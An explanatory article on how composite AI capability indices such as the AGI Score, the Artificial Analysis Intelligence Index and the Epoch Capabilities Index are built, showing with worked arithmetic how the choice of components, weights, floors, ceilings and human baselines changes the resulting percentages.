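# How composite AI capability indices are built, and what their percentages mean

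## What a composite capability index is

A composite AI capability index is a single number, computed from several tests or a list of requirements, that is meant to summarize how capable an AI system is. "57% of the way to AGI" and a leaderboard score of "62 points" are both examples. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which very roughly means an AI with abilities as broad as a person's, though each index that uses the term has its own definition.

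A composite capability index is usually built from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers and companies use to test AI models (trained systems such as OpenAI's GPT-5 or Anthropic's Claude). Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and publishes the results, runs dozens of benchmarks. One, HLE-Diamond, has 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge, and a second AI model checks each answer against the key. Another, Terminal-Bench 4.0, has 66 tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer, and automatic tests check whether the work is correct. On each of these two benchmarks, a model's score is the percentage of tasks it gets right on the first attempt.

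People in AI use the word "index" loosely. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) is a survey of the whole field, not a score. The Remote Labor Index, which tests AI on paid freelance projects, is a single benchmark.

### Why people combine benchmarks

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so near the top that it no longer separates them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, published when the model of that name launched in 2026, reported that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, 99.9% on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on the cybersecurity benchmark ExploitBench. A better successor could gain at most two points on that FrontierMath tier and none on ExploitBench. As the research group Epoch AI explains, models of very different ability get much the same result when scores are near 0% as well as when they are near 100%.

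This makes it hard to compare models across years, because tests that were difficult in 2023 are trivial now, and every model of 2023 would have scored near zero on today's difficult tests. An index can make the comparison by using models that took more than one test to link the tests together. Epoch AI's index does this, so it can support claims that no single benchmark would. For example, Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 led the field for roughly a year after March 2023, longer than any model since. The runner-up, OpenAI's o1, led for a little over three months.

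A single benchmark is also narrow. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) complain in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that most benchmarks for agents, meaning AI models that carry out long tasks on their own, cover one domain such as coding or law. Some benchmarks are also so small that, with 66 tasks for example, each task is worth about 1.5 percentage points.

Different tests can also rank models differently. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee separated Epoch AI's results by subject and found that GPT-6 Astra had set a record in mathematics but trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering. Results can also be mixed for a single release. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the new GPT-6.2 Sol gained two points on the company's general index but lost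 three on its separate index for coding agents, mostly because of a 14-point fall on one component. Whether Sol improved therefore depends on what it is used for. A composite index gives an overall answer to people who have to pick one model or want to know how fast the field is moving.

In *The State of AI Competition in Advanced Economies*, a research note from the US Federal Reserve, Haag (2026) accepts that composite indices of national AI strength are useful but warns that biases in weighting and aggregation may hide important dimensions. These indices rank countries, but AI capability indices use the same arithmetic.

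### Components and the denominator

Each benchmark or requirement in a composite index is a component. The denominator is what the index treats as the whole, so it determines what a score of 100% would mean.

A system's average score on a composite index depends on which tests the index includes. Suppose an AI system takes three tests, each marked out of 100, and scores 90 in general knowledge, 60 in coding and 30 in long-term memory. It has 180 of 300 possible points, an average of 60. The publisher then decides that a capable system should also be able to control a robot, and adds a fourth test, on which the system scores 0. The system now has 180 of 400 possible points, and its average falls to 45.

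The system's abilities are the same on both days. Its score fell from 60% to 45% because the index added a robotics test, which raised the total marks available but not the marks the system earned. Both figures are correct, since the system has 60% of the marks on the list of three tests and 45% of the marks on the list of four. Further testing can't settle which list better captures "capability", because that depends on what the word should cover.

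### The choices behind every index

A publisher can also change the number without adding a test. The table shows the effect of changing one of the publisher's decisions at a time while the toy system's three results stay the same.

| Decision | Calculation | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of the three tests | (90 + 60 + 30) ÷ 3 | 60 |
| Add a fourth test, on which the system scores 0 | (90 + 60 + 30 + 0) ÷ 4 | 45 |
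| Give full marks on the memory test at 60 points, not 100 | (90 + 60 + 50) ÷ 3 | 66.7 |
| Let general knowledge count for half the total | 0.5 × 90 + 0.25 × 60 + 0.25 × 30 | 67.5 |
| Report the lowest score, not the average | lowest of 90, 60 and 30 | 30 |

The same set of results therefore yields scores from 30 to 67.5, and someone could defend the method in each row. For example, the lowest-score rule suits someone who thinks a system is only as general as its weakest ability.

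Real publishers face the same decisions, starting with what to include. Kan and colleagues built a benchmark, GDPx, from 206 tasks in eleven domains, including chip design, biology and quantitative trading. They left out government and real estate because they expect AI to matter most elsewhere, and they criticize earlier benchmarks for choosing domains by their share of the economy. GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx, and Claude Fable 5.2 came first on the list that Artificial Analysis uses. Both results can be true because the lists differ.

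The people who build an index also have to decide what earns full marks. Even when an exam has an answer key, someone has to set the pass mark. *A Definition of AGI*, a 2025 paper that scores AI systems against a list of human abilities, includes one item that covers physics, chemistry and biology. A model that is proficient in two of the three subjects gets the full two points for science, even if it fails the third.

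The publisher must also decide how to combine the parts and whether a higher score is better or worse. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organisation, publishes a Risk Index that averages six tests of hazardous behaviour on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower is better. Its *AI Safety Newsletter #66* ranked Claude Opus 4.5 as the safest leading model of late 2025, with a score of 33.6.

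Finally, publishers revise an index's list of tests as it becomes outdated. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis upgraded three components of its index, removed one and changed the weights, and by November it was using version 5. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 66 on the older version in September, and its successor, Fable 5.2, leads the new version with about 65. Because the tests changed, the lower score doesn't show that Anthropic's newer model is worse. Careful users keep scores from different versions separate. Sebastian Raschka (2026), an AI researcher who maintains a gallery of models, stores the old and new scores in separate fields and enters "N/A" for a model that has only an old one.

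### Three kinds of index

The best-known indices fall into three kinds, which differ in what their numbers are numbers of.

*A Definition of AGI*, published by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues in October 2025, defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It draws ten domains of ability, such as reasoning, memory and perception, from a psychological theory of human intelligence. A system's AGI Score is the share of the paper's listed requirements that it meets, with each domain counting for a tenth of the total. A system that solved every task on the list would score 100%. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

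The Center for AI Safety uses this definition on its public AI Dashboard to track the industry's progress towards AGI. This ambitious use depends on the claim that the list is complete, since a score of 100% is supposed to mean AGI, not just a perfect result on some tests.

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of nine benchmarks in four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge), with each category counting for a quarter. A perfect score would mean full marks on all nine benchmarks, which are in English and mostly text. Artificial Analysis tests speech, other languages and visual reasoning separately. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62, second to Claude Fable 5.2 and ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 59.

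These figures are for the models' highest effort settings, at which a model uses the most computation on each task. Artificial Analysis gives the earlier GPT-6 Astra 57 points at maximum effort and 43 at low effort, a wider gap than that between most rival models at the top of the table.

Developers use the index to compare products. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) called the Chinese model Qwen 3.8 27B "truly astonishing" after it scored 52 in August. Qwen has 27 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and it scored one point below a model with 753 billion. AI companies also pay attention to the index, and Anthropic had Artificial Analysis evaluate Fable 5.1 before its release. Artificial Analysis, which publishes the index, says that it has limitations but is more useful for comparing language models than any other metric.

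GPT-5 has an AGI Score of 57%, and GPT-6 Astra, a much later and stronger model, has 57 points on the Intelligence Index. The two numbers are not comparable. The AGI Score is the share of a list of human abilities that a model has, while the Intelligence Index is an average over nine hard benchmarks that Artificial Analysis chose partly because current models still fail many of the tasks.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a fitted scale with no maximum, rather than a percentage. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes a scale built on nearly 40 benchmarks, though a model needs results on only four of them. A statistical procedure uses these results to estimate the difficulty of each benchmark and the capability of each model together, so success on a hard benchmark is stronger evidence of capability than success on an easy one. To convert the estimates into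 convenient numbers, Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 by convention.

Lee's analysis gave GPT-6 Astra an ECI score of 166, ahead of Fable 5.1 at 164. A score means little until it is compared with another model's. Astra is 16 points above GPT-5, a gap four fifths as large as the one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The ECI has no maximum score, so a model's score can't be expressed as a percentage of one.

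Such a scale is useful for measuring the pace of progress. Epoch AI used it to argue that progress sped up in April 2024, with the best score rising almost twice as fast afterwards. According to a set of notes titled *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic adopted a version of the method that combines internal and public benchmarks for safety evaluations of its model Claude Mythos Preview. Commentators cite the ECI alongside the Intelligence Index, and their results sometimes differ. In *AI #195*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) noted that GPT-6.2 Astra matched Fable 5.2 on the ECI but trailed it by three points on the Intelligence Index.

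A top rank on the ECI also doesn't show whether a model is good enough for any particular purpose. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) of Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from the organisation's daily work and judged the results by the standard it expects of an employee. None of the six met that standard, including the two ranked highest on the ECI.

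## Choosing the list of requirements

Hendrycks and colleagues' list is a test for current models. Because a score of 100% is supposed to mean AGI, the list also implies that an AGI doesn't need any ability that isn't on it.

### From a definition to ten domains

Hendrycks and colleagues use "a well-educated adult" to mean a single person, not all well-educated adults combined. Their list therefore includes science and history at roughly the level of a good school-leaver, but not the expertise of a surgeon or a tax lawyer.

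The ten domains come from a psychological theory called Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory (CHC). Most of the evidence for it comes from factor analysis. Psychologists give many people many different tests, then use this statistical method to find groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. Suppose that people who know a lot of words also tend to know a lot of history, but that neither result helps much to predict how fast they can spot a symbol on a page. Psychologists would infer that the first two tests depend on one ability and the third on another. A century of such studies has produced a hierarchy, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and narrow abilities such as induction at the bottom.

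Hendrycks and colleagues turned the broad abilities into their domains, then divided each domain's 10 points among smaller abilities. Long-term memory storage, for example, has 4 points for associative memory, 3 for meaningful memory and 3 for verbatim memory. Of the 4 points for associative memory, 2 are for linking different kinds of information, such as a face and a name, 1 is for sticking to a user's preferences without a reminder, and 1 is for carrying out a procedure the user taught the model earlier. Meaningful memory is remembering the gist of a story, film or past event, and verbatim memory is reproducing something exactly, such as a phone number or a diagram.

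Testers have to ask these memory questions in a new session, usually after the equivalent of two days or a week of other experience, and with tools such as internet search switched off. Otherwise a model could pass by rereading the earlier conversation. Hendrycks and colleagues call workarounds like this "capability contortions" and don't want to give credit for them.

Human testers do the grading. For some abilities, the authors name a benchmark and a pass mark, but they usually treat a good result as necessary but not sufficient, or as sufficient only after the tester checks that the model didn't memorize the answers. For other abilities, they describe the task and give examples. A tester might show the model the film *Wicked* and ask who took credit for a piece of magic, or listen to the model's voice and judge whether it sounds natural.

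Manual grading lets testers replace a saturated benchmark with a harder one without changing the definition, but it also allows two careful people to give the same model different scores. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this and leave readers to decide whether a particular grader's judgment is reasonable.

### The scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5

| Domain (10 points each) | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
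|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Recognizing letters, comprehension, composition, English usage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, induction, understanding other minds, planning, adapting to new rules | 0 | 7 |
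| Working memory | Holding and changing text, sounds and images in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning new things and keeping them | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently, without inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding, generating and searching images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech recognition, voice, rhythm, musical judgment | 0 | 6 |
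| Speed | Ten simple tasks against the clock | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

One version of the paper gives GPT-5 a score of 58%, because its summary table lists 5 points for working memory. The detailed table for that domain adds up to 4 points, with 2 for text, 0 for sound, 1 for images and 1 for combining them. Hendrycks and colleagues give the total as 57% on their website.

*AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, by Khoja and Hiscott (2025), who collaborated on the project's public explanation, attributes most of GPT-5's gain to images, audio, mathematics and a larger context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). Vision and hearing, which GPT-4 lacked, account for 10 of the 30 points gained, or a third of the measured progress.

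The website has scores for these two models only. Khoja, a co-author of the definition, has since written that newer models make him more confident in his forecast for reaching 95%, but he didn't give new scores. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and its 57% is not an estimate for late-2026 models.

In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd expects the later GPT-5.4 to do better, especially on memory, when it runs inside an agentic harness (software that gives a model tools and lets it work through long tasks), but he highly doubts that it would reach 100%. The improvement would depend partly on how the grader treats notes that the harness saves to a file and feeds back to the model in a later session. Hendrycks and colleagues would allow a memory module that keeps adjusting the model itself, but they regard searching a database as a way of hiding the model's weak memory. A grader who gave full marks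 for saved notes would add up to 10 points to a model's score, enough to raise GPT-5 from 57% to 67%.

### What the list includes and leaves out

Hendrycks and colleagues use the human mind as their template because humans are the only existing example of general intelligence. Some requirements are included because psychologists test people on them. A model earns a point for naming enough uses of a pencil in 60 seconds, and another for reacting quickly to a single signal. An engineer who had never seen a human intelligence test probably wouldn't list either as something an AI needs.

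The authors leave out physical skills such as movement and touch because they want to measure the mind, not the quality of its "actuators or sensors". The boundary is not entirely clear, since the speed domain includes a point for moving a mouse pointer, which a model can do with a virtual mouse, and the hearing domain includes 3 points for the quality of the model's voice.

The list of requirements also omits economic value. The paper notes that the iPhone has generated billions of dollars without being generally intelligent, so earning money can't be what makes something an AGI. It uses a separate term, "Replacement AI", for an AI that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. An AI could therefore score 100% and still be unable to do many jobs.

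Memory storage, memory retrieval and working memory are separate domains, so memory is worth 30 points in total, compared with 10 for mathematics. Social intelligence has no domain of its own, but parts of it appear in other domains. Empathy is under common sense, and the ability to work out what other people believe is under reasoning.

Hendrycks and colleagues give the ten domains equal weights because they don't know which abilities matter most in an AI, so speed counts as much as mathematics. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system with 90% for speed and nothing for memory storage would get 9 points towards AGI for its speed, although it couldn't retain anything between sessions. Critics have proposed other ways to combine the same ten results, including *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), but changing the average doesn't settle which results to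 include.

The paper acknowledges most of these limitations. It says that its conception of intelligence isn't exhaustive, its examples are in English and culturally specific, its knowledge tests are selective, and other collections of tasks could be reasonable. Todd goes further and guesses that even 100% wouldn't be enough for AGI, because some of the missing abilities will be hard to benchmark. If he is right, adding the domains that people already know how to test won't close the gap alone.

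### The same results under other lists

The table below keeps every published mark and changes only the list. All domains count equally within each list, and a merged domain gets the average of the marks it replaces.

| List | Calculation for GPT-5 | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The published ten domains | 57 ÷ 100 | 27% | 57% |
| Add an eleventh domain, such as physical skill, with a score of 0 | 57 ÷ 110 | 24.5% | 51.8% |
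| Drop hearing and speed | 48 ÷ 80 | 30% | 60% |
| Merge long-term storage and retrieval | 55 ÷ 90 | 27.8% | 61.1% |
| Merge all three memory domains | 51.7 ÷ 80 | 28.8% | 64.6% |
| Make the three kinds of long-term storage separate domains | 57 ÷ 120 | 22.5% | 47.5% |
| Drop general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics | 28 ÷ 70 | 12.9% | 40% |

Merging storage and retrieval is the least obvious of these. GPT-5 has 0 for storage and 4 for retrieval, so the merged domain gets 2. Its total falls from 57 out of 100 to 55 out of 90, which is 61.1%. The percentage rises because two of its weak domains have gone from a fifth of the list to a ninth.

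The same arithmetic limits how much one added domain can change the average. If a list has *n* equally weighted domains and a model averages *m* percent on them, adding a domain on which it scores *s* percent changes the average by (*s* − *m*) ÷ (*n* + 1) points. For GPT-5, a score of 0 on the new domain would lower the average by 57 ÷ 11, or about 5.2 points, and a perfect score would raise it by 43 ÷ 11, or about 3.9, so the result must fall between 51.8% and 60.9%. A larger shift requires several changes to the list at once, or a change that splits or removes a group of domains on which the model is unusually strong or weak.

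No selection or merger of the ten domains could put GPT-4 ahead of GPT-5, because GPT-5 did at least as well in every domain. But the claim that GPT-5 is more than halfway to AGI depends on the list, and it is false on two of the lists in the table. The apparent pace of progress also depends on the list. GPT-5 leads by 30 points on the published list, by 25 if the three kinds of storage are separate domains, and by almost 36 if all the memory domains are merged.

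### Lists that draw the boundary elsewhere

Other researchers have drawn up lists that differ from the ten published requirements at least as much as these alternatives do.

Google DeepMind's framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), also starts from human cognition and has ten parts, called faculties. They are perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, problem solving, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking), social cognition, and a faculty that covers planning and self-control. Memory is a single faculty, and none is devoted to mathematics, reading and writing, or general knowledge.

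GPT-5 earned 29 of its 57 points in those three school subjects. Without them, its score is 40% (last row of the table). The 40% isn't a DeepMind score, because GPT-5 would presumably get some credit for its knowledge under memory and for its mathematics under reasoning. Nobody can work out its marks for attention or metacognition from the AGI Score, either.

DeepMind also proposes a different procedure. As *Gubernaut* (2026), a paper about a controller for AI agents, summarizes it, evaluators would use private test questions, give the same tests to people, and show where a model falls within the human range on each faculty. DeepMind names metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition as areas where good tests are scarce. Its list is harder to apply than Hendrycks and colleagues', partly because it includes faculties that evaluators can't yet measure well.

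*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), a framework for interpreting AI performance, also draws on CHC but gets a very different list. Its measure of generality has four cognitive domains (quantitative, fluid, visual and verbal reasoning) and one sensory and motor domain. A system gets 0, 0.5 or 1 in each. The average of the cognitive marks counts for half of the generality score. The sensory and motor mark counts for the other half, because the paper's authors consider the body central to human cognition.

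In a rough conversion, GPT-5's published results suggest scores of 1 for mathematics, 1 for language, and 0.5 each for reasoning and vision, for a cognitive average of 0.75. If it gets 0 for the sensory and motor domain, its generality is 0.375. If a grader gives it 0.5 there because it can process images and speech, its generality is 0.625. That one debatable score changes the result by 25 points out of 100. Both the domain and its weight come from a judgment about embodiment, and Hendrycks and colleagues made the opposite judgment.

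Another approach is to base the list on work. Todd quotes OpenAI's definition of AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A list based on that definition would include rhythm or reaction time only where a job needs them. The tasks in OpenAI's benchmark GDPval are closer to what such a list would contain. The University of Sydney (2026) describes them as based on real work products, such as project documents and data analyses, and contrasts them with Humanity's Last Exam, an academic benchmark in which mathematics makes up 41% of the questions.

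The Center for AI Safety tracks both the AGI Score and the Remote Labor Index, which uses freelance projects from 23 job categories. In October 2025, when GPT-5 scored 57% on the AGI Score, Mazeika and colleagues reported in *Remote Labor Index* that the best AI agent could complete only 2.5% of the projects to a professional standard. By November 2026, Anthropic had reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

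The gap between 57% and 2.5% comes partly from the choice of list and partly from the scoring. The AGI Score gives partial credit for each ability, while a freelance project counts only if the whole result is good enough. Still, someone who wanted to know in 2025 how close AI was to replacing freelancers would have learned very little from the AGI Score, which, according to its own paper, doesn't directly predict automation.

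### Whether psychology makes the list less arbitrary

Many lists are possible, so it matters whether there is a good reason to prefer one. Hendrycks and colleagues prefer theirs because it comes from what they call the most empirically validated model of human intelligence. One of them, Kevin McGrew, is a leading CHC researcher.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which sets out criteria for judging claims about AGI, makes a good case for taking the list from psychology. It points out that psychologists had settled the list's broad structure before anyone tested an AI against it, so a company can't drop the domains where its model does badly without openly revising the definition, and a model can't pass by excelling at a favourable subset.

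GPT-5's zero for long-term memory storage suggests that taking the list from research on human abilities helps expose gaps in AI systems. Chatbots sold very well without this ability, and a developer who compiled a list from the popular AI benchmarks of 2025 could easily have left it out. CHC researchers included it because people need it and differ in how well they do it.

But CHC theory determines the list of domains less fully than this defense implies. In their appendices, Hendrycks and colleagues match the ten domains to thirteen broad CHC abilities. General knowledge covers two and speed covers three. If each of the thirteen abilities were a separate domain and received the score of its current domain, GPT-5's total would fall to 55.4% and GPT-4's would rise to 31.5%.

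Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, describe long-term storage and retrieval as one broad ability in CHC, the merger that gives GPT-5 61.1%. They reduce the scheme to two dimensions in their own model, reasoning about new problems and acquired knowledge, to keep the equations manageable. They don't propose this as a test for AGI, but an index that averaged GPT-5's marks on those two, 7 out of 10 for reasoning and 9 for general knowledge, would give it 80%.

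The authors also added requirements of their own. They name a corresponding narrow CHC ability for most items, but not for the 4 points for avoiding hallucinations (confidently stated falsehoods) or the 3 for voice. Both are sensible requirements for a chatbot, but the authors included them because they thought an AI should meet them, as someone would when making a list by hand. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* makes a similar distinction between the theory, which has an independent origin, and the adaptation of the tests, the weights and the passing criteria, which are discretionary choices that the authors need to disclose.

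A deeper objection is that CHC is a theory of how people differ from one another. Factor analysis detects an ability only when people's scores vary, so it would miss anything that every healthy adult could do equally well. Keeping a task's purpose in mind through a working week may be partly like this. An AI could completely lack such an ability, and a list based on human test results might omit it.

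The groupings may not carry over to machines either. People who are good at reasoning tests tend to do well on other cognitive tests, but GPT-4 scored 8 out of 10 for general knowledge and 0 for reasoning. Hendrycks and colleagues say they didn't weight reasoning more heavily because the human correlation need not hold for AI. That is a fair reason, but it also weakens the argument for borrowing the domains, since psychologists used those correlations to find them.

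There is some evidence that the human categories don't match the causes of failure in AI. Models do worse than most people on Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test that uses visual patterns, when they see the pictures. Khoja and Hiscott report that when top models get the same puzzles as text, they score 15 to 40 points higher and do better than most people. They also describe an engineer who enlarged the puzzles in another reasoning benchmark without changing the logic, and found that models did much worse. The AGI Score counts these failures under reasoning, but Khoja and Hiscott suspect that the main problem is perception.

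The list may count related weaknesses several times. Of the 43 points that GPT-5 lacks, 6 are in visual processing, 3 are in visual working memory and 2 are in induction, which includes the picture puzzles. Better vision might recover points in all three domains, and a single technical advance would then look like broad cognitive progress.

One could instead give many tests to many AI models and use factor analysis to group the results into domains, which might produce a much shorter list. Hendrycks and colleagues cite research finding that various AI abilities correlate highly with the amount of computation used in training, so one factor might account for much of the difference between models. But this list would describe how AI models differ from each other, and would have to change as developers found new ways to build them. It also wouldn't reveal an ability that people have and every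 model lacks, such as memory storage, on which GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero.

A map of human abilities is therefore a reasonable place to look for gaps if AGI is defined as matching a person. The objection applies more strongly to the percentage. Researchers can use CHC to justify testing memory, reasoning and hearing, but it doesn't imply that an AI that has mastered one of the ten domains is a tenth of the way to AGI.

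## Deciding what counts as zero and as 100 percent

After choosing a list, the publisher of an index has to turn each raw result into a mark. Some benchmarks produce a percentage of correct answers, others a rating with no upper limit. Normalization means rescaling these results so that they share one scale, usually 0 to 1 or 0% to 100%. The usual formula is:

normalized score = (score − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

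The floor is the raw score that counts as 0%, and the ceiling is the raw score that counts as 100%. With a floor of 20 and a ceiling of 80, a raw score of 50 becomes 30 ÷ 60, or 50%. If the ceiling is 100 instead, the same score becomes 30 ÷ 80, or 37.5%. A publisher who leaves raw percentages unchanged is still choosing a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 100.

### Marks for guessing and for doing nothing

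On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that picks at random gets about 25%. Epoch AI therefore counts the random-guessing score as zero before it fits its capabilities index. A raw 25% becomes 0%, 40% becomes 20%, and 70% becomes 60%. With ten options, random guessing gets about 10%, so a raw 40% becomes 33.3%. A model that does worse than chance gets a negative score, unless the publisher changes negative scores to zero.

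This correction assumes that a model that is guessing is equally likely to choose any option, which isn't always true. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) examined five subjects from MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark, and found that many models tend to choose "All of the above" when it is an option. Outside econometrics, it was usually the right answer. A model with this tendency starts above 25% on such questions even if it is only guessing.

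Tests without multiple-choice questions can also give marks for doing nothing. AutomationBench-AA, a component of the Intelligence Index, has AI agents do office work in simulated versions of apps such as Gmail and Salesforce. Its checks include objectives, which the agent must achieve, and guardrails, which it must not break and which pass if it does nothing. If a task had six objectives and four guardrails and every check earned one mark, an agent that did nothing would score 40%. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, Artificial Analysis gives marks only for objectives, and none if the agent breaks a guardrail.

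It treats its knowledge test, AA-Omniscience, differently. One of the test's two scores is 1 minus the hallucination rate, so a model that declined every question would get full marks on that score but zero for accuracy.

Removing easy questions also raises the level of performance that counts as zero. Artificial Analysis counts only 40 of the 70 problems in CritPt, a set of difficult science problems, towards its index. It removed the 30 that seven leading models had solved on all five attempts. Suppose a new model solves those 30 and half of the rest. It scores 50 out of 70 (71.4%) on the full set, but 20 out of 40 (50%) on the harder set. The formula gives the same 50% if 30 correct answers on the full set count as zero. The harder set separates strong models better, but two weak models that differ only on the 30 easier problems will get the same score.

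### Flawed questions

If a benchmark's answer key has errors, a model that solves those problems correctly loses marks. A perfect model would then score less than 100% on the benchmark, and a publisher who knows how many questions are flawed can count that lower score as 100% on the index.

FrontierMath is the most extreme example. Its Tiers 1–3 range from undergraduate problems to ones for advanced graduate students, and Tier 4 is research-level mathematics. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a second version, which corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, according to the change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Together, the corrected and removed problems made up 42% of the benchmark.

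Many models had results only on the first version, so Epoch AI rescales those results instead of discarding them. It puts the error rate at 43% for Tiers 1–3 and 40% for Tier 4. The ceiling is therefore 57% for Tiers 1–3 and 60% for Tier 4, so a raw score of 40% becomes about 70% (40 ÷ 57) on Tiers 1–3 and about 67% (40 ÷ 60) on Tier 4.

This calculation assumes that models earned marks only on sound problems, which make up 57 of every 100 in Tiers 1–3. If 5 of the model's 40 marks per 100 problems came from flawed problems, it solved only 35 of the 57 sound ones, or 61%. If 10 did, it solved 30, or 53%.

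The assumption is plausible for FrontierMath, where answers are hard to guess. Epoch AI's notes to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describe a sample problem with a mistake in its wording. Several models correctly answered the problem as worded, but their answer didn't match the key. The automatic grader made an error on another problem, and Epoch AI had to regrade old answers.

The rescaled scores may still be a little too high. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) gives GPT-5.5 Pro a raw score of 52.4% on Tiers 1–3 of the first version, which rescales to 92%. When the second version came out, Claude Fable 5 had the top score, 87%, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). If Epoch AI had also tested GPT-5.5 Pro on the new version, it scored no higher than 87%. The gap between 92% and 87% could be explained if three percentage points of the raw score came from flawed questions, though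 the corrected problems may also be harder than the ones that were sound from the start.

The error rate is also an estimate. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. If 100% means solving every problem without a fatal error, a raw score of 40% would have become 60% at that rate. A month later, the estimated error rate had risen, and the same raw score would have become 70%.

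On other benchmarks, models can often score points on flawed questions. *Healthy LLMs?* (2025), which introduces a multiple-choice benchmark on UK public health guidance, estimates that 5.5% of its questions are invalid. Epoch AI's method would put the ceiling at 94.5%. The paper puts it at about 97%, because most of the invalid questions have two equally good answers, and a model that picks one of them will match the answer key about half the time. A raw score of 90% becomes 95.2% with the lower ceiling and 92.8% with the higher one.

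Errors in an answer key can reward memorization. Two researchers at the University of Colorado Boulder found 63 wrong answer keys among 5,406 MMLU questions, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). A model that knew every correct answer would score 98.8%, while one that had memorized the key would score 100%, or 101.2% if scores were rescaled so that 98.8% counted as 100%.

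Before lowering a ceiling, a publisher needs to check what an error rate is a percentage of. Stanford HAI reports error rates of up to 42% on widely used benchmarks, with the highest on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Its source is a study by Truong and colleagues, who used statistics to find the 50 most suspicious questions on each benchmark and had experts check them, so the figure covers only those questions. It probably isn't a percentage either, since any percentage of 50 questions would be an even number and Stanford HAI's chart includes 9%, 23% and 31%. The 42 looks like a count of flawed questions out of 50, which would match the 84% that Truong and colleagues give as their highest rate. They cite an earlier review that found about 5% of GSM8K invalid. A publisher who took 42% as the error rate for the whole test would set the ceiling at 58% and turn a raw score of 95%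 into 164%.

The size of the correction also depends on what counts as a flaw. Truong and colleagues reviewed the first 100 GSM8K questions and judged about 30 invalid, but nearly all of these had a sound question and answer key. The problem was the grading program, which on one question accepted "$7" and rejected "$7.00". A publisher with a better program would need a much smaller correction.

Lowering the ceiling divides every model's score by the same number, so it can't change the ranking on that benchmark, but correcting the questions can. Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 moved from third from the bottom on GSM8K to second from the top after a revision. Epoch AI found similar rankings on the original and corrected versions of FrontierMath. The results may differ because top models' scores on GSM8K are so close that a few bad questions can reorder them.

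The highest achievable score on a coding benchmark can also be below 100%. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026), OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. If no model can pass a broken task, the highest possible score is about 70%, and GPT-5.5's score of 58.6% is about 84% of that maximum.

### Human performance as 100 percent

Another option is to set 100% at human performance. Stanford HAI does this in a chart that covers eleven benchmarks, from image recognition to PhD-level science. For each benchmark and year, the chart shows the best model's result as a percentage of the human baseline, the score that people got on the same test. A model at 100% therefore matches the human score, which may be less than a perfect score.

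A model's raw score can be far from its percentage of the human baseline. On OSWorld, which tests whether an agent can operate a computer, the best model reached 66.3%, within 6 points of the human score. If people score 72%, the model is at 92% of the human baseline but fails a third of the tasks. Stanford HAI also writes that performance on the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified rose to "close to 100%" in 2025. The same chapter gives raw scores of about 76% for GPT-5.1 and 77% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, both released late that year, so "close to 100%" presumably refers to the human baseline too, though a reader could easily take it to mean that AI had solved nearly every task.

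The result also depends on which people took the test. Suppose a model scores 63 on a test where ordinary adults average 40, specialists average 70, and a team of specialists gets 90. The model is at 158% of human performance compared with ordinary adults, 90% compared with specialists, and 70% compared with the team. Stanford HAI uses the established baseline for each benchmark. The relevant people differ between PhD-level science and reading comprehension, so the chart's 100% line is unlikely to represent one kind of person.

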